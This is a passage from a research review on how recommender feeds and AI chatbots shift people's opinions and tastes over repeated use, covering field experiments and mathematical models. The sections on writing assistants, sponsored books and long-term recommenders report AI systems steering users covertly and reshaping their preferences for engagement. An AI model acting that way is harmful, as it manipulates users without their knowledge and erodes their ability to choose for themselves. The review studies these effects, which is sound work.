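If they did add up, a longer experiment should find a larger effect. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same technique on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 participants. They compared five ways of ranking posts with the platforms' own rankings. One method promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, while another added news from reputable outlets across the political spectrum.

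Taken together, the five methods reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points. The two most effective methods reduced the index by 0.042 and 0.044 SD. Stray and colleagues had preregistered the pooled comparison and ten main outcomes. The methods had no significant effect on seven of those outcomes, including empathy for the other side, news knowledge and support for political violence.

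An effect of 0.027 SD moves about 1 person in 100 across the median. After months of altered feeds, the thermometer result was no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues had found after a week. This is some evidence that small shifts don't keep accumulating, but the two treatments differed. Stray and colleagues altered feeds only on desktop computers, so participants who mostly used their phones saw few of the changes. Their methods also mainly added constructive posts, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the hostile ones.

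Stray and colleagues argue that a small effect could still be valuable because a platform can apply a new ranking to everyone and keep it running indefinitely. This policy argument is reasonable, but it assumes the exposure continues. The last survey took place while the feeds were still altered, so the experiment did not test whether participants' warmer feelings would have lasted once the ordinary algorithm returned.

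Affective polarisation changed in both reranking experiments but not when Gauthier and colleagues turned on X's algorithm, probably because the feeds changed in different ways. X's algorithm showed people more entertainment as well as more activists, and its mix of posts was not designed to affect how people feel about the parties.

### A month of one politician's tweets

The closest live test of mere exposure to a person is a month-long Twitter experiment that Tetsuro Kobayashi and a colleague ran in Japan before a national election in 2013, when the platform, now X, was not yet algorithmic. Only one randomly chosen group followed Tōru Hashimoto, the mayor of Osaka and co-leader of the Japan Restoration Party. Pfister and colleagues contrasted this experiment with their mock elections.

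The National Institute of Informatics' press release *ネット選挙の効果をフィールド実験によって検出* (2013) gives the results measured just after voting ended. On a scale from 0 to 100, warmth towards Hashimoto fell by 3.86 points in the control group and by 0.19 among his new followers. Warmth towards his party fell by 0.49 points in the control group and rose by 3.5 among the new followers. Following him had no detectable effect on people's votes, their opinions on issues or their knowledge of those issues.

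Hashimoto's tweets therefore seem to have prevented a decline in his popularity more than they won him new admirers. The institute attributed the effect to mere exposure, and the absence of any change in knowledge or opinions supports this. But the tweets also contained Hashimoto's messages about himself and his party, so readers could have warmed to his tone or jokes without learning anything about policy.

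Warmth towards the party could still affect votes despite the null result on voting. Suppose warmth has an SD of 25 points, and 10% of people feel warm enough to vote for the party. If everyone became 4 points warmer, the party's share would rise to about 13%. An experiment would need about 1,700 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. The shift in warmth is much easier to detect, but it is too small to change most people's votes.

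### When the recommender learns from the intervention

An experiment on a live platform can change the recommender as well as the user. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large short-video platform that was trying to reduce late-night use. For a randomly chosen group of users, the platform gave a higher ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. to videos in which celebrities encouraged people to go to sleep. The remaining users were controls.

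The campaign had the opposite effect. During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treated group than in the control group, and overall use was 2.18% higher. Some of the increase lasted for weeks after the platform stopped promoting the videos.

Luo and colleagues think that many users already liked celebrity content but that the recommender had underestimated their interest. Because it seldom showed them such videos, it had little data to correct the estimate. The campaign supplied that data, and when the recommender next updated, it showed these users more celebrity videos of other kinds.

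A made-up example with the techno listener shows how this can happen. Suppose she would finish 70% of techno tracks, but the app has counted only 8 finishes in 20 plays, or 40%, and will add more techno only if the figure passes 50%. In an ordinary week it plays her one techno track. Even if she finishes it, the figure rises only to 9 out of 21, or 43%, and the app doesn't add more techno. Then a promotion plays her 20 techno tracks in a week and she finishes 14. The figure is now 22 out of 40, or 55%, so the app keeps playing more techno after the promotion ends, even though her taste hasn't changed.

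Use rose immediately, which fits this explanation better than a taste that grew with repetition. Luo and colleagues also found that later recommendations gave more weight to related content, as their explanation predicts. But they measured what people watched, not how much they liked it. Some users may have developed a habit of late-night viewing during the campaign, or come to enjoy celebrity videos more as they saw more of them.

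The result matters for any experiment that uses later behaviour to measure persistence. If people keep watching techno videos after a promotion ends, either they or the recommender may have changed. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only by testing people's choices where the updated recommender has no control, or by restoring its earlier settings.

### Short-video feeds

Short-video apps seem especially likely to create this kind of loop, because they learn from signals that users do not deliberately send. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), researchers ran TikTok accounts to test how the main feed responds to watch time and explicit feedback. Both signals changed how much personalised content appeared, but it was difficult to make the feed stop showing an unwanted topic. Marking a video "Not interested" was the most effective explicit signal, but the option was hard to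 find.

A person can therefore keep seeing a topic long after she has tired of it, which limits any protection against boredom from skipping. For the same reason, heavy exposure to a topic is poor evidence that someone wants it. The accounts belonged to researchers, so the audit shows how the feed behaves but not how it affects viewers.

A recommender may also move people from one topic to a related one. Solheim and Wang (2026), in *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media*, cite an earlier field experiment in which social media algorithms suggested more weight-loss content to users who had shown interest in body positivity, a movement that encourages people to accept their bodies. If those users watched it, their viewing history would look like a growing interest in weight loss. To find out what users actually prefer, Solheim and Wang planned an experiment in which at least 1,000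 young women would say which videos they would pay to avoid and then watch a simulated feed for ten minutes.

Imitations like this are still the usual way to study attitudes on short-video apps. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026) had participants use a purpose-built version of TikTok for four minutes to test whether pro-China influencers change American opinions of China. Luo and colleagues' experiment shows that a live short-video feed can change viewing for weeks, but there is no comparable live evidence on how such feeds affect viewers' tastes or opinions.

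### What live experiments have not measured

The experiments on feeds and political attitudes lasted between a week and six months. The Pandora experiment on advertisements ran longer, but it did not measure what people liked. Someone who has used a feed daily since she was 13 may have had ten years of exposure, much of it before her opinions were settled. Adults who already use a platform are a poor guide to the effects of such exposure. Even the people who turned on X's algorithm had probably used it before, because it was the default and users had to opt out of it.

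Researchers have also rarely checked whether effects last after a feed returns to normal. The unfollowing experiments had a six-month follow-up, but the treatment could still have been affecting what participants saw. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after their experiment ended, while the other experiments that changed a feed's ranking measured attitudes with the change still in place.

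Tastes outside politics have received even less attention. Platforms have run many experiments on music, films and shopping, but these experiments usually measure clicks, plays and purchases, which depend on what the platform shows. Nobody seems to have published a direct test. Such a test would randomly vary how often a feed shows people an unfamiliar genre of music over several months, then let them choose music freely on another service.

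Finally, nearly all these experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people and leave everyone else's unchanged. If a platform changed its ranking for all users, creators would start making whatever the new ranking rewarded, and people would see different posts from their friends. Stray and colleagues expect this to increase the benefits of their methods. The same process could increase the effects of an algorithm that rewards outrage, and an experiment that randomises individual users cannot measure that increase.

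## Experiments on repeated use of AI chatbots and writing assistants

A feed chooses among existing posts, songs and videos, whereas an AI assistant, such as a chatbot or a tool that suggests the next words of an email, composes new text in response to what the user has just written. Some assistants also use information from earlier conversations. An assistant with a slant can express it in new words every time, so users may not tire of it as they do of a repeated picture or song. The simulated voice assistant in Epstein's experiments had little of this flexibility, since participants picked their questions from a short list.

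Most experiments on AI assistants last a single session. They measure how much one encounter can change people's preferences, a baseline for judging the added effect of repeated use.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two groups had an assistant, based on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers set it up so that its suggestions favored the view that social media is good for society in one group and bad in the other.

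People who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue for the position it suggested as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant shifted answers the other way by a similar amount (*d* = 0.19). Most people did not notice the slant. Even when the suggestions contradicted people's own views, only 30% disagreed that the suggestions were balanced.

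Participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, and the lean did not grow as they wrote. Jakesch and colleagues think this pattern does not fit gradual persuasion by good arguments. They suggest that some people inferred their opinion from what they had just written, as Bem's theory predicts. The size of the shift also fits this explanation, since it is close to the effect of arguing for higher fees without AI in the 39-laboratory essay experiment.

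*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education, either alone, with an AI assistant that favoured testing, or without help after reading a list of the AI's arguments (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

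The assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. It had a stronger effect than the list, so new information cannot explain the whole shift. Opinions also moved among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions. These participants were not a random subset, but the result suggests that an assistant can influence users who never adopt its words. One possible reason, described in *Reactive Writers* (2026), is that people who write with AI spend less effort retrieving ideas from memory and more on evaluating and developing the ideas on the screen.

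In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking weeks before the writing task. They warned some participants about the AI's bias before the task and told others immediately afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift in opinions. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

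All these participants gave their opinions soon after writing, when they may have wanted to seem consistent with their essays. Neither team checked whether the shift lasted or whether writing more essays would have increased it. The assistants were also deliberately and strongly slanted, so an ordinary assistant with a slight slant would probably shift opinions less in one sitting.

### One persuasive conversation

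A chatbot can also argue openly for a position. In the largest test, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models for an average of about nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

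Models instructed simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, while those instructed to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. One month after a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), conversations with another chatbot changed moral judgements for at least two weeks.

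These results give a benchmark for how far argument can shift opinions, but they provide little evidence about repetition, because nobody in Hackenburg's experiments returned day after day to hear the same case. The persuasion also seems to have come largely from new information, since each extra factual claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change. Someone who hears the same ten claims again the next day gets no new information, so there is no reason to expect another 10 points of change.

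A change in people's attitude ratings may not change what they do. The experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared how 15 combinations of AI model and conversation style affected attitudes and behaviour, including signing a petition. The combinations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Learning more from a conversation predicted a larger change in attitude but not in behaviour.

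Warnings seem to work better when a chatbot argues openly than when an assistant suggests text. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of a misconception. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people were told beforehand that its training data favoured the opposing party. The warning gave them a partisan reason to discount its arguments. People who write with an assistant put its arguments into their own essays, and may no longer think of them as someone else's.

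### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). That month, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro began testing how far a chatbot could steer a purchase (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026). They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

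| How participants shopped | Share who picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

The chatbot format made little difference unless the researchers told the models to persuade. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the effect. People chose sponsored books most often in conversations where the chatbot raised doubts about the other books or described them briefly and flatly. The researchers did not control when the models used these tactics, so the tactics may not have caused the extra choices.

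After choosing, participants could swap their book for a dollar. Between 61% and 70% of each group took the dollar. People whom the chatbot had steered were no more likely to take it, which Salvi and colleagues interpret as a sign of real conviction. This does suggest that people wanted the promoted books as much as others wanted theirs. But most people evidently did not want any of the books very much, and a chatbot can easily influence a choice between things someone barely cares about. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 more percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot.

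Changing the chatbot's output may protect shoppers better than a label does. *Just Ask for a Table* tested short user instructions on models told to favour expensive sponsored flights. The most effective instruction cut sponsored recommendations to about one-fiftieth of their previous rate in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. The experiment measured the models' recommendations and did not involve human shoppers.

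### Three hundred trials with a biased AI

The clearest evidence of a shift that grows with repetition comes from a task in which people judged faces. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the first 50 participants answered "sad" 53% of the time.

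The researchers trained a neural network on those answers, and it answered "sad" 65% of the time. It exaggerated the bias because the human answers were so inconsistent. When a network can find few reliable patterns in its training data, favouring the more common answer improves its score. Another network, trained on random answers of which 53% were "sad", answered "sad" every time.

Next, new participants did 300 trials of the task with a partner, in six blocks. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the partner's and could then change theirs. The table shows the answers they gave to each set of faces before seeing the partner's.

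| Actual partner | What participants believed | "Sad" answers, first block | "Sad" answers, last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| Other people | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |

Participants who knew their partners were human answered "sad" 51.5% of the time on average, with no significant change over the trials. These partners were also less biased than the AI, answering "sad" only 55% of the time, so the comparison between AI and human influence is not entirely fair. Results from the other two groups indicate that both the AI's more biased answers and the belief that they came from an AI contributed to the drift.

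Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, in which small errors grow into large ones, but no group's average went past that of the AI or human answers it saw. People ended up answering "sad" 61% of the time with an AI that did so 65% of the time, and 55% of the time with human answers that were "sad" 55% of the time. They may simply have been learning to match those answers, in which case the drift would stop once they did. For it to continue, someone would have to train a new AI on their more biased answers.

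A task with moving dots gave a similar result. An algorithm overstated the share of dots moving to the right by about 25 percentage points, and participants' own estimates became about 5 points too high on average, with the error growing over the session. An accurate algorithm made people more accurate. In another experiment, people chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager's, before and after seeing AI-generated pictures of financial managers, most of them white men. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% after, while the choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns hardly changed.

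These are judgements about facts, so they do not meet the definition of a preference. Participants were told that the AI was trained for the task and were not shown the correct answers, so it was reasonable for them to learn from it. It is unclear whether they would defer as much about what they enjoy, and the researchers did not check whether the bias lasted beyond the session.

### A month with a friendly chatbot

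In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came much closer to testing how repeated exposure affects preferences. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a chatbot and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The versions differed in how much they behaved like a friend, for example by joking, simulating emotion or claiming personal experiences. To control this, the researchers used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal activity as it generates text. They multiplied the pattern by a dose, λ, from −1 to +1. At −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at +1 it was intensely friendly. The typical model released in 2025 was about as friendly as the chatbot at a dose of 0.28.

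After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because ratings of the friendly versions had fallen by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the cold ones had risen by 0.19. The rise is much as mere exposure would predict. Ratings of the friendly versions fell even though the chatbot's words were new every day, which suggests that people can tire of a conversational style as well as of a particular item.

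Wanting the chatbot did not follow the same pattern as liking it. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Sadness was 6 points higher with the friendly versions, and it rose over the month for everyone, slightly faster with friendlier versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so it may reflect the approaching end more than a steadily growing attachment.

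Intentions to seek AI companionship are closer to a preference, and by the end of the month they were 5.8 points out of 100 higher (interval 3.2 to 8.5) among people who had used the friendly versions than among those who had used the cold ones. The effect peaked at a moderate dose of friendliness, about 0.5, and was smaller at the highest dose.

Kirk and colleagues also grouped people by whether their liking and their sadness had risen or fallen. For 23%, liking fell while sadness grew, which the researchers regard as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that friendly versions produced one extra case for every 23 users. Both trends are noisy, so some people will fall into this group by chance, which makes the 23% less reliable than the difference between versions.

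Memory made little difference in these trials. Some of the chatbots could draw on a participant's earlier conversations, and people clearly noticed, but this had no effect on how engaging or likeable they found the chatbots. In Hackenburg's experiments, giving a model information about the user never increased persuasion by more than a point. Memory may matter more over years.

### Choosing between a person and a chatbot

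Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, measured preference more directly. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with a person or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, so many did not get their choice. People who talked to an AI for five minutes were more willing to choose one afterward, even if they had originally asked for a person.

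Much of this may be learning. Before the conversations, participants expected people to be more supportive than AI (*d* = 0.43), but also more judgemental (*d* = 0.71). If they underestimated how supportive a chatbot would be, a few sympathetic messages from it could correct that.

In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day for 28 days. Their preferences for support moved away from humans and towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. Mere exposure does not easily explain this, because people who kept to other subjects also talked to the AI every day. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that a month of emotional conversations raised interest in future AI companionship by 7.5 points more than a month of conversations about politics.

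### Varying only the number of sessions

Everyone in these month-long groups had roughly the same number of conversations, so comparing the groups shows the effect of a chatbot's manner or topic, not of repetition. In a second experiment by Kirk and colleagues, however, 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered the final survey a month later. The friendly versions had no significant effect on participants' interest in AI companionship (1.3 points, compared with 5.8 after daily use).

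This comparison is the best available hint that repetition matters, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two experiments. Also, people who had a single conversation were measured a month later, whereas daily users had only just finished, so some of the difference could come from how recently people had talked to the chatbot.

In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) collected four weekly conversations with AI from each of 770 Italian adults. Each participant kept to one subject, such as climate change, and reported after each session how far their opinion had changed. Everyone had four sessions, so there is no comparison group with fewer. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered finished all four, and those who stayed may have been people who enjoyed arguing with an AI. The researchers also told the models to point out fallacies in users' arguments,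 so participants did not receive a fixed message repeatedly.

A direct test would randomly assign people to one, five or twenty conversations with the same slanted assistant. It would end every group's conversations on the same day and measure preferences a month later, without the assistant. Two more groups could have twenty conversations each, one hearing the same few points in identical words and the other hearing them reworded each time, to test whether rephrasing prevents boredom. Splitting a sample the size of Kirk's into these five groups would leave about 400 people in each, enough to detect a difference of about 0.2 SD between two groups but not one of 0.12 SD.

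## Mathematical models of whether small shifts accumulate

The longest experiments on how feeds and chatbots affect people's opinions ran for about six months, but people use these systems for years. Suppose a music app increases a listener's liking for techno by 0.05 standard deviations in a week, a shift that few experiments could detect. After a year, her taste might have changed a great deal, or it might be close to where it was after a month. The outcome depends mainly on how much of each week's shift lasts into the next week.

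### How much survives from week to week

Suppose the app adds a shift of *g* every week, and the listener keeps a share ρ of whatever shift she already had. Her total shift after *n* weeks is

*S*ₙ = ρ*S*ₙ₋₁ + *g*

If ρ is below 1, her total shift approaches a ceiling of *g*/(1 − ρ), at which point she loses as much each week as the app adds. The table shows her total shift in SDs when *g* is 0.05.

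| Share kept each week | After 10 weeks | After a year | After ten years | Share left three months after exposure ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | almost none |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5% |
| 95% | 0.40 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 51% |
| 99% | 0.48 | 2.03 | 4.97 | 88% |
| 100% | 0.50 | 2.60 | 26.00 | 100% |

The app has the same weekly effect in every row, so the assumed decay determines whether the shifts accumulate. With no decay and a constant weekly gain, even a shift of 0.005 SD a week adds up to 2.6 SD over ten years.

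The table also shows why testing people again after exposure stops can be more informative than running a longer experiment. After ten weeks, the totals for 95% and 100% retention differ by only 0.10 SD, and researchers would need about 1,600 people per group to detect that difference reliably. If they stopped the exposure then and retested people three months later, the totals would be 0.21 SD with 95% retention and 0.50 SD with 100%.

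Few studies have measured retention. In the British experiment on persuasive chatbots, roughly 40% of the opinion change remained a month after a conversation with GPT-4o. If the change faded at a constant rate, people kept about 80% of it each week, which would limit the accumulated shift to 0.25 SD in this example. Other evidence is mixed. Most of the support that Rick Perry's advertisements won disappeared within a week or two, while ratings of chosen odours held for at least a week.

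But the shifts may not fade at a constant rate. Perhaps 40% of each shift is permanent and the rest disappears within a month. A single follow-up after a month would give the same result in both cases, but the permanent portions would keep accumulating. Each week would add 0.02 SD, and the total would pass 1 SD within a year. A second follow-up at three months could tell the cases apart, because about 5% of the shift would remain if it faded at a constant rate and 40% if that portion were permanent.

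The weekly gain may also shrink. On Zajonc's logarithmic curve, the second week of equal exposure adds roughly half as much as the first, the third week a third as much, and so on. Even if the listener forgot nothing, she would move only about 0.23 SD in a year and 0.34 SD in ten.

A recommender could counteract her forgetting by playing more techno as her liking grows. Suppose this adds a weekly gain of *k* times her existing shift. The equation becomes *S*ₙ = (ρ + *k*)*S*ₙ₋₁ + *g*. With 80% retention, a *k* of 0.1 doubles the ceiling to 0.5 SD. At 0.2, that gain exactly replaces what she forgets, and her liking grows by 0.05 SD every week without limit. Above 0.2, the growth accelerates. Nobody has measured *k* in people, and the best-known models of recommenders make very different assumptions about it and about forgetting.

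### Preference amplification

Much of the worry that small shifts accumulate comes from mathematical models, not from experiments. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) presents one of the most influential. It describes each item by a list of numbers *x*, which represent features such as genre and length, and the system's estimate of a user by a matching list *u*. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score *s*. The system predicts that the user will like the item with probability σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)), which is 50% when the score is zero. The system shows high-scoring items more often and adjusts *u* after each reaction to improve its predictions.

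The user drifts because her true chance of liking an item differs from the prediction:

true chance = σ(*s*) + γ × *a* × 2.33*s* × *e*^(−*s*²)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is her sensitivity to influence, and *a* is a factor that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a techno track has a score of 0.5. The system predicts a 62% chance that she will like it, but the true chance is 79%. The system raises its estimate to match, which raises the score, and her true chance again exceeds the prediction. At a score of 2 the gap is half a percentage point, but it never reaches zero. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that *u* therefore grows at every step. In their simulations, the chance of liking each item moved towards either 0 or 1.

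This drift depends entirely on γ. If γ is zero, the user behaves as predicted and, on average, the system's estimate does not change. Kalimeris and colleagues call the drift their main assumption. They simulated values of γ from 0.2 to 0.8 but did not estimate any from people's behaviour. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), a summary for general readers, describes the inclination to drift as slight. But even at 0.2, the lowest value simulated, this inclination adds 7 percentage points to a predicted 62%.

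The proof also doesn't show how fast preferences grow, which Kalimeris and colleagues leave as an open question. A step in the model has no fixed length in days, and the user never forgets. Curmei and colleagues also question the direction of cause and effect. In the model, the system's estimate directly changes what the user likes, whereas a real recommender can influence her only through what it shows her.

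Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week trial at Facebook with about 37,000 users in each of two groups. Borderline nudity had made up more than a quarter of the videos these users saw in a week. For one group, the platform cut the ranking scores of such videos to a tenth. That group saw fewer of them and interacted with content up to 2% more. The trial did not measure users' tastes, so it cannot test the drift assumption. If anything, the result counts against the assumption, because people who had come to prefer these videos should have interacted less when the platform showed them fewer.

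### Models that pull people back

Curmei and colleagues started from psychological effects and wrote a rule for each. Under their mere exposure rule, every item moves a user's preferences a fixed fraction of the way towards itself. Under their rule for hedonic adaptation, the tendency for changes in enjoyment to wear off, preferences move a fixed fraction of the way back to a baseline. If *p* is the user's preferences, *v* the item and *b* the baseline, the two rules together give

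*p*ₙ₊₁ = *p*ₙ + *m*(*v* − *p*ₙ) + *h*(*b* − *p*ₙ)

where *m* is the strength of exposure and *h* the strength of adaptation. If the app keeps playing the same track, her preferences settle at a fraction *m*/(*m* + *h*) of the distance from the baseline to the track. With *m* at 0.1 and *h* at 0.01, values that appear in the simulations, she ends up 91% of the way there. If the two forces are equally strong, she stops halfway. Curmei and colleagues prove that preferences cannot grow without limit under any of their rules, and they regard unlimited growth as an implausible prediction in other models.

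Under the exposure rule, each item closes a fixed fraction of the distance between a user's taste and the item, so the items furthest from her taste move it the most. This is nearly the opposite of what happened in laboratory experiments, where repetition did not make people like items with negative meanings.

Under a third rule, based on surprise, preferences move towards items that turn out better than the user's recent average and away from those that turn out worse. In this model, if a recommender always plays her favourite, her enthusiasm grows until her expectations catch up. A slight disappointment then sets off a decline, and she loses interest before the cycle starts again with something else. Curmei and colleagues know of no such cycle in the psychological literature and suggest that their formula may be at fault.

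Curmei and colleagues cite experiments showing that exposure and adaptation effects both exist. In one, each extra showing of an invented product's shape raised ratings of its attractiveness by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, or by only 0.03 when the showings drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In others, people's happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and a minute into it, and happiness with a sticker fell by 4.5 points over three days. We cannot infer the values of *m* and *h* over months from effects measured over seconds or days, and Curmei and colleagues did not test their rules on data from a real platform.

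*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) also assumes that people's original tastes continue to influence them. A user's profile is a weighted average of those tastes and the items she is likely to consume. If her original tastes have a weight of 1 and the items have a combined weight of 0.25, her profile settles a fifth of the way from her original tastes to the items. Under the model's conditions, there is exactly one stable profile and users approach it exponentially fast. Kalimeris and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion largely because nothing in their model draws users back to their original tastes.

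### Recommenders that gain by changing people

So far, the recommender has changed people's preferences only as a side effect. Curmei and colleagues also tested one that shows only items in the direction a user's preferences have recently moved. It did worse than a standard recommender when preferences were fixed, but when they followed the exposure rule, it produced higher engagement and more varied consumption because it kept users' preferences moving. A platform that measured only engagement and variety would count this as an improvement.

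Carroll and colleagues, whose simulations Russell cited to the Senate, trained a recommender to maximise engagement over ten interactions. Their simulated users tend to adopt tastes they expect to make future feeds more enjoyable. A user rates a possible new taste by how much she would enjoy the feed she expects, giving 90% of the weight to her enjoyment with her present taste and 10% to her enjoyment with the new one. When predicting future feeds, she overestimates the share of whatever is common in her current one. If it is 60% techno and 40% jazz, she expects future feeds to be about 77% techno, which makes her more likely to adopt a taste for techno.

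In Carroll and colleagues' model, users with some tastes are also more predictable than users with others. Predictable users are easier to please, which rewards the recommender for moving users towards those tastes. The table compares this recommender with one that maximises only immediate engagement, and with a version that must also choose content suited to users' original tastes and to the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

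| Recommender | Engagement | Value of the same content by users' original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term, with penalties for shifting users | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term recommender gained nearly a third more engagement than the short-sighted one by showing content that would have been worthless to users before their preferences changed. Even the short-sighted recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, though less.

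The simulation shows what a capable system would do if people chose convenient tastes and some tastes were more profitable than others, but it does not test either assumption. Carroll and colleagues took the rule for changing tastes from an economic theory, set its weights themselves, and deliberately chose conditions in which manipulation would benefit the system. Curmei and colleagues add that Carroll and colleagues do not discuss whether people choose their tastes this way when using a recommender.

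### Simulations from 2026

Newer simulations use more realistic data but still have to assume how people choose. Barlacchi and colleagues used the records of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 Last.fm listeners to simulate two years of consumption, retraining the recommender every month. Each person's simulated consumption became less varied over time, whatever share of recommendations they followed. Comparing users only at the end had suggested that those who followed more recommendations could have more varied consumption.

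The tested shares included zero, so following recommendations cannot explain the whole decline. Repetition was already part of how the simulated users chose when they ignored the recommender, since 40% of the items they considered came from their own most frequent past choices and another 40% from generally popular items.

The measure of variety may also exaggerate the decline. Barlacchi and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a person has consumed every item in her history equally often and approaches 1 when a few items dominate. Suppose a listener plays one favourite track and one new track every week. Her Gini coefficient is 0.17 after two weeks and 0.41 after ten, because she has played her favourite ten times by then and each other track only once. If the simulation counts a user's whole history, as the definition suggests, the coefficient can rise without any change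 in habits.

Across all users, consumption became more concentrated on popular items, but the increase slowed over time. Barlacchi and colleagues interpret this as a system approaching saturation. Their model tracks what people consume but doesn't measure how much they like it.

Della Lena and colleagues assume that tastes are fixed and show how someone could misjudge her own taste for years without any shifts accumulating. Suppose the listener overrates techno by one point and underrates running by one point. If the app plays techno only when she runs, the two errors cancel out and every session is exactly as enjoyable as she expected, so she has no reason to revise either estimate, however many sessions she has.

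Partly separating techno from running helps her learn. Suppose that in 100 sessions she hears techno in 50 and runs in 50. If 45 sessions include both, the variance of her estimate for techno is about four times as high as it would be if only 25 did, even though she hears the same amount of techno. In the model of Della Lena and colleagues, recommending popular combinations slows learning, while breaking up familiar ones speeds it up. Nobody has yet tested this model of learning on users of a recommender.

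Samsun Knight of the University of Toronto built a model in which enjoyment of a style rises with exposure and then gives way to boredom. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes two simulated recommenders. One does not separate familiarity from quality, so when a user ignores an unfamiliar genre, it rates the genre as bad. The other accounts for the effects of familiarity but optimizes only for the short term. Both explore too little and repeat favourites until people tire of them. Adding moderate errors to the predictions made users better off in the long run, because the errors exposed them to new styles and gave them a rest from old ones.

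On this account, an accurate recommender mainly prevents new tastes from forming. Knight's example is hip-hop. Many rock listeners disliked it at first, and an engagement-based system might have ranked it low in the 1980s. The experiments in earlier sections mostly tested whether people came to like what they saw repeatedly, so they would not detect a taste that never developed. Laboratory and streaming data provide some support for the rise and fall of liking, but Knight's model covers tastes that develop over ten or twenty years and involved no human participants.

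### Simulated users built from language models

Some researchers replace equations with AI agents that simulate users. In *SimUSER*, Bougie and Watanabe (2025) created 1,000 agents with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave each a personality inferred from a real person's ratings and a memory of what it had watched. When the real person had rated half the films on a list, the agents correctly distinguished rated from unrated films 79% of the time. Bougie and Watanabe then used the agents to study several influences on users, including the exposure effect.

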